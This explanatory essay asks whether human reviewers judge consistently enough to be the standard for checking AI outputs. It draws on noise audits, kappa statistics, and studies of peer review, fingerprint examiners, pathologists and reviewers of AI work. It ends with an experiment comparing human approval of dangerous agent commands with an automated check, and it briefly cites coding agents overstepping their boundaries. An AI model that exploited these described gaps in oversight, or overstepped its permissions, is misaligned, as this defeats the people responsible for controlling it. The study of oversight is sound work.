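# Are human reviewers consistent enough to be the gold standard for checking AI outputs?

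## The question and how consistency is measured

Companies and researchers usually treat human judgement as the measure of whether an AI system's output is acceptable. A human reviewer reads the answer, code or proposed command and approves or rejects it. When engineers later build a program to do this checking, they commonly score it by how often it matches people's decisions. Both practices assume that people judge consistently enough to serve as a standard.

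In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that people are "not terribly consistent" and that "human-in-the-loop", in which a person approves or rejects an AI system's actions before they take effect, "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The remarks appear in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. On 21 June Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* (2026) reported that two internal problems had persuaded Amazon to prefer automated permission policies. According to The Next Web, these policies have three layers: fixed prohibitions on destructive actions, a limit on what each AI agent may do, and permissions that the system generates for each task. Brandwine would keep a named person accountable for each agent. In April Francis deSouza, chief operating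 officer of Google Cloud, described a similar shift from human-led defence to AI-led defence with human oversight.

A gold standard, in Brandwine's sense, is the judgement or measurement that testers treat as correct while they test something else. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), for example, took the consensus of human raters as correct when grading how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. It compared three model judges, which are language models that grade an AI system's outputs, with that consensus. Their agreement with it ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 on kappa, a scale explained below on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria. This design counts every mismatch as the model's error, even if the human raters were wrong.

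An automated check is any program that passes, blocks or scores an output, such as a model judge, a fixed rule, a software test or a proof checker. An automated oversight layer is a set of these checks between an AI system and the world that does work a reviewer would otherwise do. Amazon's permission policies are an example.

### From the remark to an argument

Brandwine's remark is two short sentences, and most of the examples he gave concern attention that fades over repeated approvals, which is a different failing from inconsistency. Getting from the remark to a policy takes a longer argument, and a reasonable reconstruction has four steps:

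1. Reviewers are inconsistent.
2. A gold standard must be consistent.
3. Automated checks are more consistent than reviewers.
4. So the right comparison for an automated oversight layer is reviewers as they really perform, not a flawless person.

Steps 1 and 3 are factual claims, which anyone can test by giving people and programs the same cases twice and counting the reversals. The results will vary with the task and the kind of program, but Step 3 is open to dispute. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work supplies much of this subject's vocabulary, said in an interview with Frueh (2022), *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that algorithms are free of noise, meaning that they give the same answer when presented with the same problem twice. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a book notice in the Michigan Law Review, objects that this describes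 rules a programmer writes by hand. It faults Kahneman and his co-authors for also calling machine-learning programs noiseless, since those programs derive their rules from examples.

Step 2 is a claim about what a standard is, so no experiment will settle it. Consistency is plainly not enough. On the University of Chicago's podcast Big Brains, Cass Sunstein, one of those co-authors, gave the example of a bathroom scale that reads five pounds too high every morning, which is consistent but always wrong. It is less obvious that consistency is necessary, because a surveyor can average ten shaky readings into a good one, and a panel of reviewers might do the same with verdicts. But a standard's random variation must be small enough, after any averaging, not to hide the errors it is meant to reveal. If reviewers reverse their own verdict on one case in ten, and their mistakes are random, each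 single verdict is wrong about one time in twenty. Even a flawless automated check will then appear to have an error rate of about 5%.

Step 4 is a recommendation, and the other three steps are not enough to support it. "Comparison" could mean that reviewers and the automated layer judge the same cases and are both scored against a separate answer key, or that the reviewers' judgments are the answer key. Steps 1 and 2 are reasons not to use a single reviewer's judgments as the answer key. But the first kind of comparison needs an answer key too, and anyone who accepts the argument still has to say where the right answers come from.

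A check can also outperform human reviewers without being good enough to use. If reviewers let half of all destructive commands through, a check that lets 40% through is better but may still miss too many. An operator can use the comparison to decide whether to replace the reviewers, but whether to run the agent at all depends on how much damage the remaining misses would do.

### Bias and noise

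To say how inconsistent reviewers are, one has to separate inconsistency from other kinds of error. Kahneman, Sunstein and the strategy professor Olivier Sibony did this in their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*. Bias, as Kahneman explained to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, is the average of the errors in a set of judgements, and noise is their variability. The two combine by a simple equation:

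mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Errors are squared because those in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. As Vasant Dhar observes in his review of *Noise* for the Los Angeles Review of Books, if two offenders both deserve five years and receive three and seven, the average is right even though both sentences are wrong.

To apply the equation to a review task, suppose the right severity score for an AI output is 5, and four reviewers score it 5, 6, 8 and 9. Their errors are 0, 1, 3 and 4, which average 2, so the squared bias is 4. The scores average 7, and their mean squared distance from that average is 2.5, which is the squared noise. The sum, 6.5, equals the average of the four squared errors. Someone with only the four scores could calculate the noise but not the bias, which requires knowing the right score.

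That difference makes noise much easier to study than bias. In what the book calls a noise audit, an auditor gives the same realistic cases to people who do interchangeable jobs and measures how much their answers vary. Kahneman stressed to Nesterak that the auditor does not need to know the correct answer.

In the best-known audit, an insurance company had several dozen underwriters, who set policy prices, each price the same cases on their own. Kahneman said on Freakonomics, a radio programme and podcast, that he had asked the executives beforehand to guess the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. The usual guess was about 10%. The median was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, though Kahneman tends to round it to 50% in interviews. A 10% gap would mean premiums of $10,450 and $11,550 for the same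 customer, while a 55% gap would mean roughly $8,000 and $14,000. The company's claims adjusters, who decide what to pay out, differed by a median of 43%.

Nobody at the company had known, which impressed Kahneman about as much as the number did. This ignorance seems to be general. strategy+business also reports that when the three authors asked 828 senior executives across a variety of industries how much experts' judgements vary, the median answer was 10%. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro about a similar exercise in which analysts at an investment firm valued one company from identical accounts, and any two of them differed by 44% on average.

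These percentages do not apply to the review of AI outputs, because an underwriter picks a number from a wide range, while a reviewer mostly chooses between pass and block. Two reviewers can disagree about how bad an output is and still both block it. The method still applies, as does the warning that an organisation can have a large noise problem for years without noticing.

The book also divides noise by where it comes from. Level noise is the difference between judges in overall severity: one reviewer blocks 4% of an agent's actions and a colleague with the same workload blocks 15%. Pattern noise is what remains once those averages are out of the way. Two reviewers may both block 10% of actions, yet one is strict about anything that touches customer data and the other about deleting files. When such a difference lasts, the book calls it stable pattern noise. The rest is occasion noise,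 the part that depends on the moment, as when a reviewer passes a command on Monday and blocks an identical one on Friday for no better reason than mood or weather. The squares add up again:

noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The authors estimate that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, and that the stable part of pattern noise is larger than the occasional part. If that holds for people who review AI outputs, making them equally strict overall would leave most of the noise.

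The labels "bias" and "noise" cause some confusion. Los Angeles Review of Books calls a lenient judge biased, which is fair when looking only at that judge's record, since the errors all lean one way. Across a whole court, the same leniency is one of many sources of scatter, and the book classes it as level noise. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* raises a deeper objection by asking why lenient judges count as noisy and average judges do not. The book defines noise as *unwanted* variation, which leaves open who decides what is unwanted. An insurance company can decide that for its premiums, but perhaps nobody can for a contested question about what an AI system may say.

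### What a tester can count

Four quantities do most of the work when someone tests a reviewer or an automated check. Two of them need no right answer.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Needs the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | How often one judge gives the same answer to the same case on another occasion | No |
| Agreement | How often different judges give the same answer to the same case | No |
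| Miss rate | The share of bad cases that a judge or check lets through | Yes |
| False-alarm rate | The share of good cases that a judge or check blocks | Yes |

Self-consistency isolates occasion noise, because the judge is the same person both times. Measuring it takes some care, since people who recognise a case may repeat their first judgment. Dhar, who teaches at New York University, marked 120 student projects twice after reading the book and relied on the class being large enough that he would forget his first marks. Agreement between different people is affected by every kind of noise. Reviewers can therefore be very self-consistent and still disagree with one another a great deal, because each applies a settled personal pattern. High agreement without self-consistency is hard to produce, because someone whose judgments change from day to day will also fail to match colleagues.

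People can mistake their own consistency for accuracy. Kahneman told Frueh that underwriters seldom learn whether a premium was right, yet they grow more confident with experience. He said they recall a similar case, feel inclined to decide the new one the same way, and take that agreement with themselves as a sign that they are right.

Miss rate and false-alarm rate are separate figures because the two errors have different consequences and a single accuracy score hides the rarer one. If 10 of 100 outputs are bad, a reviewer who flags 10 outputs, 7 rightly and 3 wrongly, has a miss rate of 30% (3 of 10) and a false-alarm rate of about 3% (3 of 90), and is right on 94 outputs. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right on 90 outputs but has a miss rate of 100%.

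### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement has the same weakness. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, see the same 100 outputs. Each flags 10 as unacceptable, and 5 of those 10 are the same for both.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 outputs, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each flagged 10 outputs at random would also agree most of the time, simply because both pass nearly everything. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

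kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond kappa* defines observed agreement as the overall probability that the two verdicts match. Chance agreement is the probability that they would match if they were unrelated. For a yes-or-no verdict, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives it as pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the rates at which the two judges flag. Here both rates are 0.10, so chance agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Random flagging at these rates would produce 18 disagreements per 100 outputs. These reviewers had 10, which is 8 fewer, and kappa is that reduction as a share of the 18.

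The 90% overstates their consistency because 85 of their 90 matches are outputs that both passed. They agreed on a third of the 15 outputs that at least one of them flagged. If their flags had never overlapped, they would still have agreed on 80 of the 100 outputs. If B approved everything without reading it, raw agreement with A would stay at 90% while kappa fell to zero. The same 90% is much stronger evidence of consistency when good and bad cases are equally common. If each reviewer flagged 50 outputs and they agreed on 90 of the 100, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

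Most of what an AI agent does is harmless, so its reviewers mostly work with data in which one label is far more common than the other. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), in which two people and a language model labelled 96 research papers, warns of its own data that raters can reach high percentage agreement by agreeing on the common negative class while showing no real consensus on the harder positive cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) scored 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which discounts chance agreement, for every judge. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48.

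Kappa has its own problem when bad cases are very rare, because a single flag can change it drastically. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 outputs and each flags one, but not the same one. They agree on 98 outputs, chance agreement is 98.02%, and kappa is −0.01, slightly worse than chance. If they had both flagged the same output, kappa would be 1, which means perfect agreement.

This happens in real evaluations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares model judges with human annotators on whether coding agents overstepped their boundaries. Gemini-3-Flash's kappa with the humans was 0.85 for file reading, but −0.01 for changes to the system's configuration and −0.02 for exhausted resources. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to how rarely the agents did either thing in some of the tasks. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions,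 the ratings on one dimension of quality matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11.

Statisticians have disagreed about how to interpret such results. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes two complaints about kappa. The first is that raters may put most cases in the same class because they correctly see that most cases belong there, and the formula gives them no credit for this. The second is that the formula is based on a model of chance in which raters always guess. Real raters don't, so the correction can subtract too much. Both complaints have force, so a low kappa on rare events is weak evidence that reviewers are careless. Raw agreement, however, is still a poor measure of consistency on the rare cases.

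Some researchers now report both numbers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does so, citing how common lopsided labels are in safety evaluation. Reporting the four counts in a table like the one above is better still, because readers can compute either figure from them and see how few flags the result depends on.

We can't tell from the four counts which reviewer was right. If reviewer A is the gold standard for the 100 outputs, B has a miss rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of about 6%, and A has exactly the same rates if B is the gold standard. If B were a program, a tester following the usual practice would publish B's rates as the program's error and never compute A's.

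### Averaging several reviewers

One response to noisy reviewers is to use more of them. The gain is predictable. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula in 1910:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a single reviewer, meaning the correlation between two reviewers' scores on the same cases, and k is the number of reviewers on the panel. R is the reliability of the panel's average score, meaning the correlation expected between that average and the average of another panel of the same size.

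The formula comes from splitting each score into a part that all reviewers share, with variance S, and an error specific to each reviewer, with variance E. For one reviewer, r = S / (S + E). Averaging the scores of k reviewers leaves S unchanged and reduces the error variance to E / k if the errors are independent, so R = S / (S + E / k). Rewriting that in terms of r gives the formula.

When two people flag at the same rate, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their verdicts, so r is 0.444 for reviewers A and B. For three such reviewers, R = 1.33 / 1.89, or about 0.71. Each additional reviewer then adds less, and reaching 0.90 takes twelve. Few operators could afford twelve people to review every action of a fast agent, but a panel of that size is affordable for a few hundred test cases.

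Sunstein told the University of Chicago that mock juries show the same effect. One person's view of how much a wrongdoer should pay is a terrible guide to another's. The average of six people is much steadier, and the average of twelve is a pretty good guide to what another twelve will say.

All this depends on the reviewers working independently. Sibony described to Sperling-Magro and Fusaro how three colleagues might forecast inflation. If they wrote their forecasts down, the numbers would differ widely, but if the boss speaks first, the others move towards the boss's number. Their close agreement then carries little information, because the second and third forecasts are partly copies of the first. A tester who put that agreement into the formula as r would overstate how reliable the panel is.

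Averaging does not remove bias either. An error that every reviewer makes belongs to the shared part S, so the formula counts it as reliability. If the written policy is ambiguous and all twelve reviewers misread it the same way, their average will contain that error in every case it affects, and R will be high.

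## How consistent people are when they judge one case at a time

Researchers have measured how much members of several professions agree with one another and, in a few cases, how much individuals agree with their own earlier judgments of the same case. These studies are a fair test of whether reviewers are inconsistent, because the participants were trained, had time to think, and judged one case at a time. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day will probably be less consistent.

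### Conference papers

Machine-learning researchers have run this test on their own peer review twice. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives. As chairs of the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, each with at least three reviewers and an area chair (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

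Of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Raw agreement was 74%, and kappa was 0.33. One committee accepted 43 papers in total, and the other rejected 21 of them.

Before the results came in, Cortes guessed that 25% of the papers would split and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median forecast on a public prediction site was about 30%, and the actual figure was 26%. So this community predicted its own noise much better than the insurance executives who expected a 10% gap between underwriters. Many researchers were still surprised to hear that the same result meant a second run of the process would have changed about half of the accepted papers.

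*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference, when submissions had grown more than fivefold. Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers without knowing that a second copy existed. They disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%, for a kappa of 0.34. Again, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. A paper rejected by one committee had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

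The researchers who submitted the papers knew about the duplication, and some argued harder for the copy with the better scores. In 50 cases they replied only to that copy's reviewers. This could have made the committees disagree more, but only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so it can't explain much of the disagreement.

Each verdict in these experiments came from a small panel, and a single reviewer would presumably have been less consistent. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 reviewer scores to estimate how much of a score depends on the individual reviewer. The model splits each score into the paper's quality as all its reviewers see it, the reviewer's general generosity, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and that paper. The variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for the remainder. Generosity is level noise, and the remainder combines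 pattern noise and occasion noise, so level noise was much the smaller problem here. Half of the variation that remained after adjusting for generosity came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share.

On that model, two single reviewers' adjusted scores should correlate at about 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two three-person committees should then correlate at about 0.75. The measured correlation was 0.55 (standard error 0.065). Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with their model, but they compare it with the 0.5 expected for single reviewers, which ignores the averaging. One possible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on a committee influenced one another, so some of the "quality" they agreed on was a view only their committee held.

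In the 2021 experiment, reviewers could also flag papers for a separate ethics check, a task closer to safety review. Across the 882 papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Raw agreement was 96%, but kappa was 0.11. Kappa is unstable for flags this rare, but a conference that relied on either set of committees would have missed most of the papers the other flagged. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag.

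### Fingerprints

Neither conference experiment showed the same committee the same paper twice, so neither measured self-consistency. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) did in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, and they also knew the right answers. Their examiners compared a mark of the kind found at crime scenes with a print taken from a known finger, and called the pair a match, a non-match or inconclusive. The initial test had 169 examiners. About seven months later, 72 of them judged 25 of the same pairs again, without being told that they had seen them before.

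When the examiners judged the same pairs a second time, they repeated 89% of their correct matches and 91% of their correct non-matches. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive". Of 265 correct matches, 20 became inconclusive or unusable and 9 became non-matches. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard pairs, so everyday casework might produce fewer changes.

Fingerprint examiners were almost as consistent after seven months as they were after about a week. Before comparing two prints, an examiner decides whether the crime-scene mark is good enough to identify anyone. When the same mark appeared twice in the initial test, typically a week apart, examiners repeated that decision 92% of the time, compared with 90% after seven months. Most of the inconsistency therefore appeared within days, so changes in examiners' skills or standards are an unlikely cause.

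Comparing self-consistency with agreement between examiners shows how much of the noise is occasion noise. If an examiner would call a certain pair a non-match with probability p on any given day, two of that examiner's decisions on that pair will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over examiners, this rate is twice the variance that comes from the occasion. The rate at which two different examiners disagree is twice the total variance, so dividing the first rate by the second gives the share of the noise that comes from the occasion.

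Ulery and colleagues found that examiners judging pairs of prints from different fingers disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. So about 70% of the noise in those decisions was occasion noise, which is variation in the same person's judgments of the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein expect lasting personal differences to outweigh the effect of the moment, but they seem to be wrong about this task. Training examiners to a common standard would therefore mainly reduce the other 30% of the noise.

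Because the researchers knew which prints came from the same finger, they could count errors as well as reversals. Examiners declared false matches in 0.1% of the comparisons where one was possible. The initial test had six false matches, each on a different pair of prints. The examiners who made them saw four of those pairs again and repeated none of the errors. Missed matches were much more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of examiners did so at least once.

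When examiners saw their missed matches again months later, they repeated 30% of them. The researchers estimate that a different examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time, so a second opinion is a good way to catch these errors and somewhat better than asking the same person again. But the 72 examiners' overall rate of missed matches was 8.8%. If their errors had been independent, a second examiner would have repeated about 9% of them, and the 19% estimate is about twice that. Some pairs mislead many people, and adding reviewers to a panel helps less on those pairs.

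### Breast biopsies

Pathologists' readings of breast biopsies guide treatment, and researchers commonly use them as a gold standard. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 readings by 115 practising pathologists in eight US states with the diagnoses of a panel of three internationally recognised experts. Each pathologist read 60 slides from a pool of 240 cases. The pathologists matched the panel's diagnosis in 75% of readings.

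In a follow-up, 49 pathologists reread their 60 slides at least nine months later. The table shows both sets of results. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Atypia is a milder abnormality that raises the risk of later cancer.

| Diagnosis | Pathologist agrees with the panel | Pathologist agrees with own earlier reading | Two pathologists agree |
|---|---|---|---|
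| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |

Pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings only slightly more often than with each other's. As with the fingerprints, much of the disagreement between two experts would also have appeared if one expert had judged the same cases twice.

The 75% figure came from test conditions that differed from normal practice. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4 to 10% of biopsies in practice, and the pathologists had one slide per case and could not ask for a second opinion. The result therefore doesn't show that nearly a quarter of breast biopsy readings are wrong, although it caused an outcry and, according to CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, seemed to suggest that they might be.

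The panel was also an imperfect standard. Its three members first read all 240 cases separately, agreed unanimously on 75% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. Their first readings matched the final diagnosis in 90% of cases overall, but in only 80% of the atypia cases. Elmore and colleagues say they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients any better than the participants' do. To check how much the choice of standard mattered, they substituted the participants' most common diagnosis for the panel's in 17 cases where the two differed and the panel had been divided, and the results hardly changed.

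The mix of cases affects how much to trust a single reading. In the test, participants diagnosed atypia 1,336 times, and the panel had called the case less serious in 200 of those (15%). According to The ASCO Post's report on a later analysis, the panel would downgrade 50% of atypia diagnoses made from a single reading. The figures probably differ because harmless biopsies are far more common in practice than in the test, so they account for more of the false alarms.

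### People judging AI work

Experts who review the work of AI systems show similar levels of disagreement. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a March 2026 study of AI-written patches, which are proposed changes to code. The patches were written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, where an automated grader runs tests to decide whether a patch solves the issue. Researchers asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches for 95 of these issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

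The researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had once merged into their code. The maintainers did not know which patches were human-written. They accepted about 68% of these, rejecting nearly a third of the changes their own projects had approved.

The 68% reflects several things. The maintainer who reviewed a patch may not have been the one who originally merged it, and a project's standards can change. The maintainers also lacked the automatic tests they normally see, although they knew the patches had passed the benchmark's grader. Their written ratings suggest that many of the rejections were narrow, since they judged the average human patch to be 90% of the way to something they would merge. With only 47 patches, the true rate could easily lie between 55% and 80%. The study also included no human patches that a project had once rejected, so it doesn't measure how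 often maintainers would reverse a rejection.

The researchers used the 68% to adjust the models' scores. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the automated grader's pass rates were on average about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers', compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The calculation assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one, and that they don't accept bad patches by mistake. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high and the real gap is wider.

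Noise therefore explains only part of the gap. Some rejections were about style or a project's coding standards, which the tests do not cover. In other cases the maintainer thought the patch broke other code or failed to fix the issue at all.

The researchers list several limits. They covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects and ran the models with one software set-up. The issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a patch that was already in the project. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after feedback, so the results do not show that these models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Newer models may also do better.

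Agreement is lower still when experts judge ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. *TASTE* measured consistency by how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

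Before the discussions, preferences matched 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Afterwards the figure was 49%, so the discussions alone did not help. It reached 68% only for preferences that researchers had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and confidence. But strongly held preferences already matched 59% of the time before the discussions, and the two figures rest on just 76 and 65 comparisons, so it is uncertain how much the discussions contributed.

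To build a benchmark from these judgements, the authors kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. The authors call this figure the experts' "accuracy", though it measures agreement with one confident colleague. The estimate is indirect because often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the authors had to compare scores from different people. For the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%.

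The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that colleague 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the models are hard to rank. The experts agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them, at least on the pairs that remained after filtering.

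The differences between people and programs were much smaller in two OpenAI benchmarks from 2025. In GDPval, professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations. Two experts preferred the same piece about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with an expert about 66% of the time. In HealthBench, doctors judged whether chatbots' answers to health questions met written criteria. GPT-4.1, used as a grader, matched the doctors' judgements better than the average doctor did in five of the seven themes. Both graders are more than a year old, and neither result shows whether the experts were right.

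Reviewers may also judge work differently when they believe a machine produced it. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested this in an experiment published in PNAS Nexus in 2026. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports that education experts reviewed identical recommended grades for the same student work, but some believed an AI system had recommended the grades and others believed a human grader had.

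When a recommended grade seemed too harsh, the experts raised it more if they thought it came from an AI. Parker reports an "equity gap" 22% larger under the AI label, but that is a relative figure, so the absolute difference could still be small. The experiment also can't show which group graded better, since the experts might have deferred too much to the human grader. Still, the result is a reason for testers to hide the source of the work, as the researchers did with the maintainers. If reviewers know they are looking at AI output, their verdicts may partly reflect the label, and using more reviewers will not average out that effect.

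### What raises and lowers agreement

Clear criteria seem to help, though few of these studies tested this directly. The NeurIPS reviewers who flagged different papers were unsure what to flag. Elmore and colleagues gave their pathologists no standard definitions, and Ulery and colleagues point to the lack of numerical criteria in fingerprint work. By contrast, pathologists scoring PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide which lung cancer patients should get immunotherapy, estimate what share of tumour cells carry it and compare that share with a fixed cut-off. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a worldwide course for 751 pathologists, in which participants scored 15 samples on one day and again on the next. Their two scores fell on the same side of the 1% cut-off 96% of the time (kappa 0.87) and on the same side of the 50% cut-off 91% of the time (kappa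 0.83). Some participants may have remembered the samples, and the fixed cut-offs may have helped as much as the training.

Experience makes a modest difference. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched Elmore's panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. This could be partly because pathologists who read more cases have learned the same conventions as the panel's members.

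A finer rating scale usually lowers agreement, because more cases fall near a boundary between categories. Fingerprint examiners repeated 90% of their decisions when they only had to say whether a mark was good enough to identify someone. They repeated 85% when they also had a middle category, for marks that could rule a person out but not identify anyone. When they had chosen the middle category the first time, they chose it again only 55% of the time. An operator who adds "needs attention" between "pass" and "block" should expect a similar effect.

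Consistency also depends on where the threshold lies. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks or special mention. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with 3 in common. Raw disagreement was only 6%, but that was barely better than chance. A reviewer who has to pick out the worst 3% of an AI system's outputs must be about as selective, although very bad outputs may be easier to recognise than very good papers.

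Much of the disagreement in all these studies is about borderline cases, so it may not show how consistent people are on clear ones. Examiners had been unanimous in the first round on whether to declare a match for 257 of the 389 matching fingerprint pairs that were shown again. Examiners later reversed that decision on only 2 of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132. At NeurIPS, the area chairs could mark a decision as one that might have gone the other way. Counting these near misses as agreement lowers the split rate from 23% to 16%. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the people in charge of split papers the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses were that the paper had been borderline and there was no real disagreement.

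Reviewers are more reliable on clear cases than the overall figures suggest, and a single expert's verdict may be a good enough standard for many of them. Pathologists almost always recognise invasive cancer. The NeurIPS reviewers were also better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence found that rejected papers with low scores tended to have had low impact, but they found no detectable relation between scores and citations among the accepted papers.

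The objection doesn't apply to errors that a reviewer overlooks. In some of the split decisions at NeurIPS, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Such a paper is not borderline once someone points out the mistake. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so neither would have had reason to think the paper was borderline.

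Calling a case clear because reviewers agree on it is also circular. Asking reviewers beforehand how hard they find a case is fairer, and their ratings are informative. Fingerprint examiners repeated 92% of the matches they had rated obvious to medium in difficulty, and 69% of those they had rated difficult. But a second examiner reached the same conclusion on only 85% of the easier matches and 77% of the easier non-matches. The ratings also did not predict which missed matches an examiner would repeat. Sending only the cases that reviewers rate as hard to a second reviewer would therefore catch some of the inconsistency but miss much of it.

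## How well people check when they approve one AI action after another

The fingerprint examiners and pathologists knew that every case called for a real decision, and the researchers had deliberately included many hard or abnormal ones. An AI agent, by contrast, may ask a person for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, the right answer is nearly always yes, and the person is usually in the middle of another task. How well people judge a single case is therefore a poor guide to how often they will notice a command they should stop.

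### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a model judge would approve or block these actions instead. To justify the change, the company reported an experiment comparing the judge with people.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

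The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Those figures are enough to rebuild the full table:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

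If either the person or the check could have vetoed each command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The rate would have been about 90.5% if the testers had caught the check's misses as often as they caught everything else. But they stopped only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. This estimate also assumes that people would behave the same way with the check running, when they might be even less attentive if they knew a program was also checking.

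Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, since even fresh testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when that command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already passed 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

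### How much weight the experiment can bear

The testers were not working on their own code. Programmers whose own files are at risk have more to lose and know better which files matter. Some testers may have reasoned that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting, in which case approving the command was sensible. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

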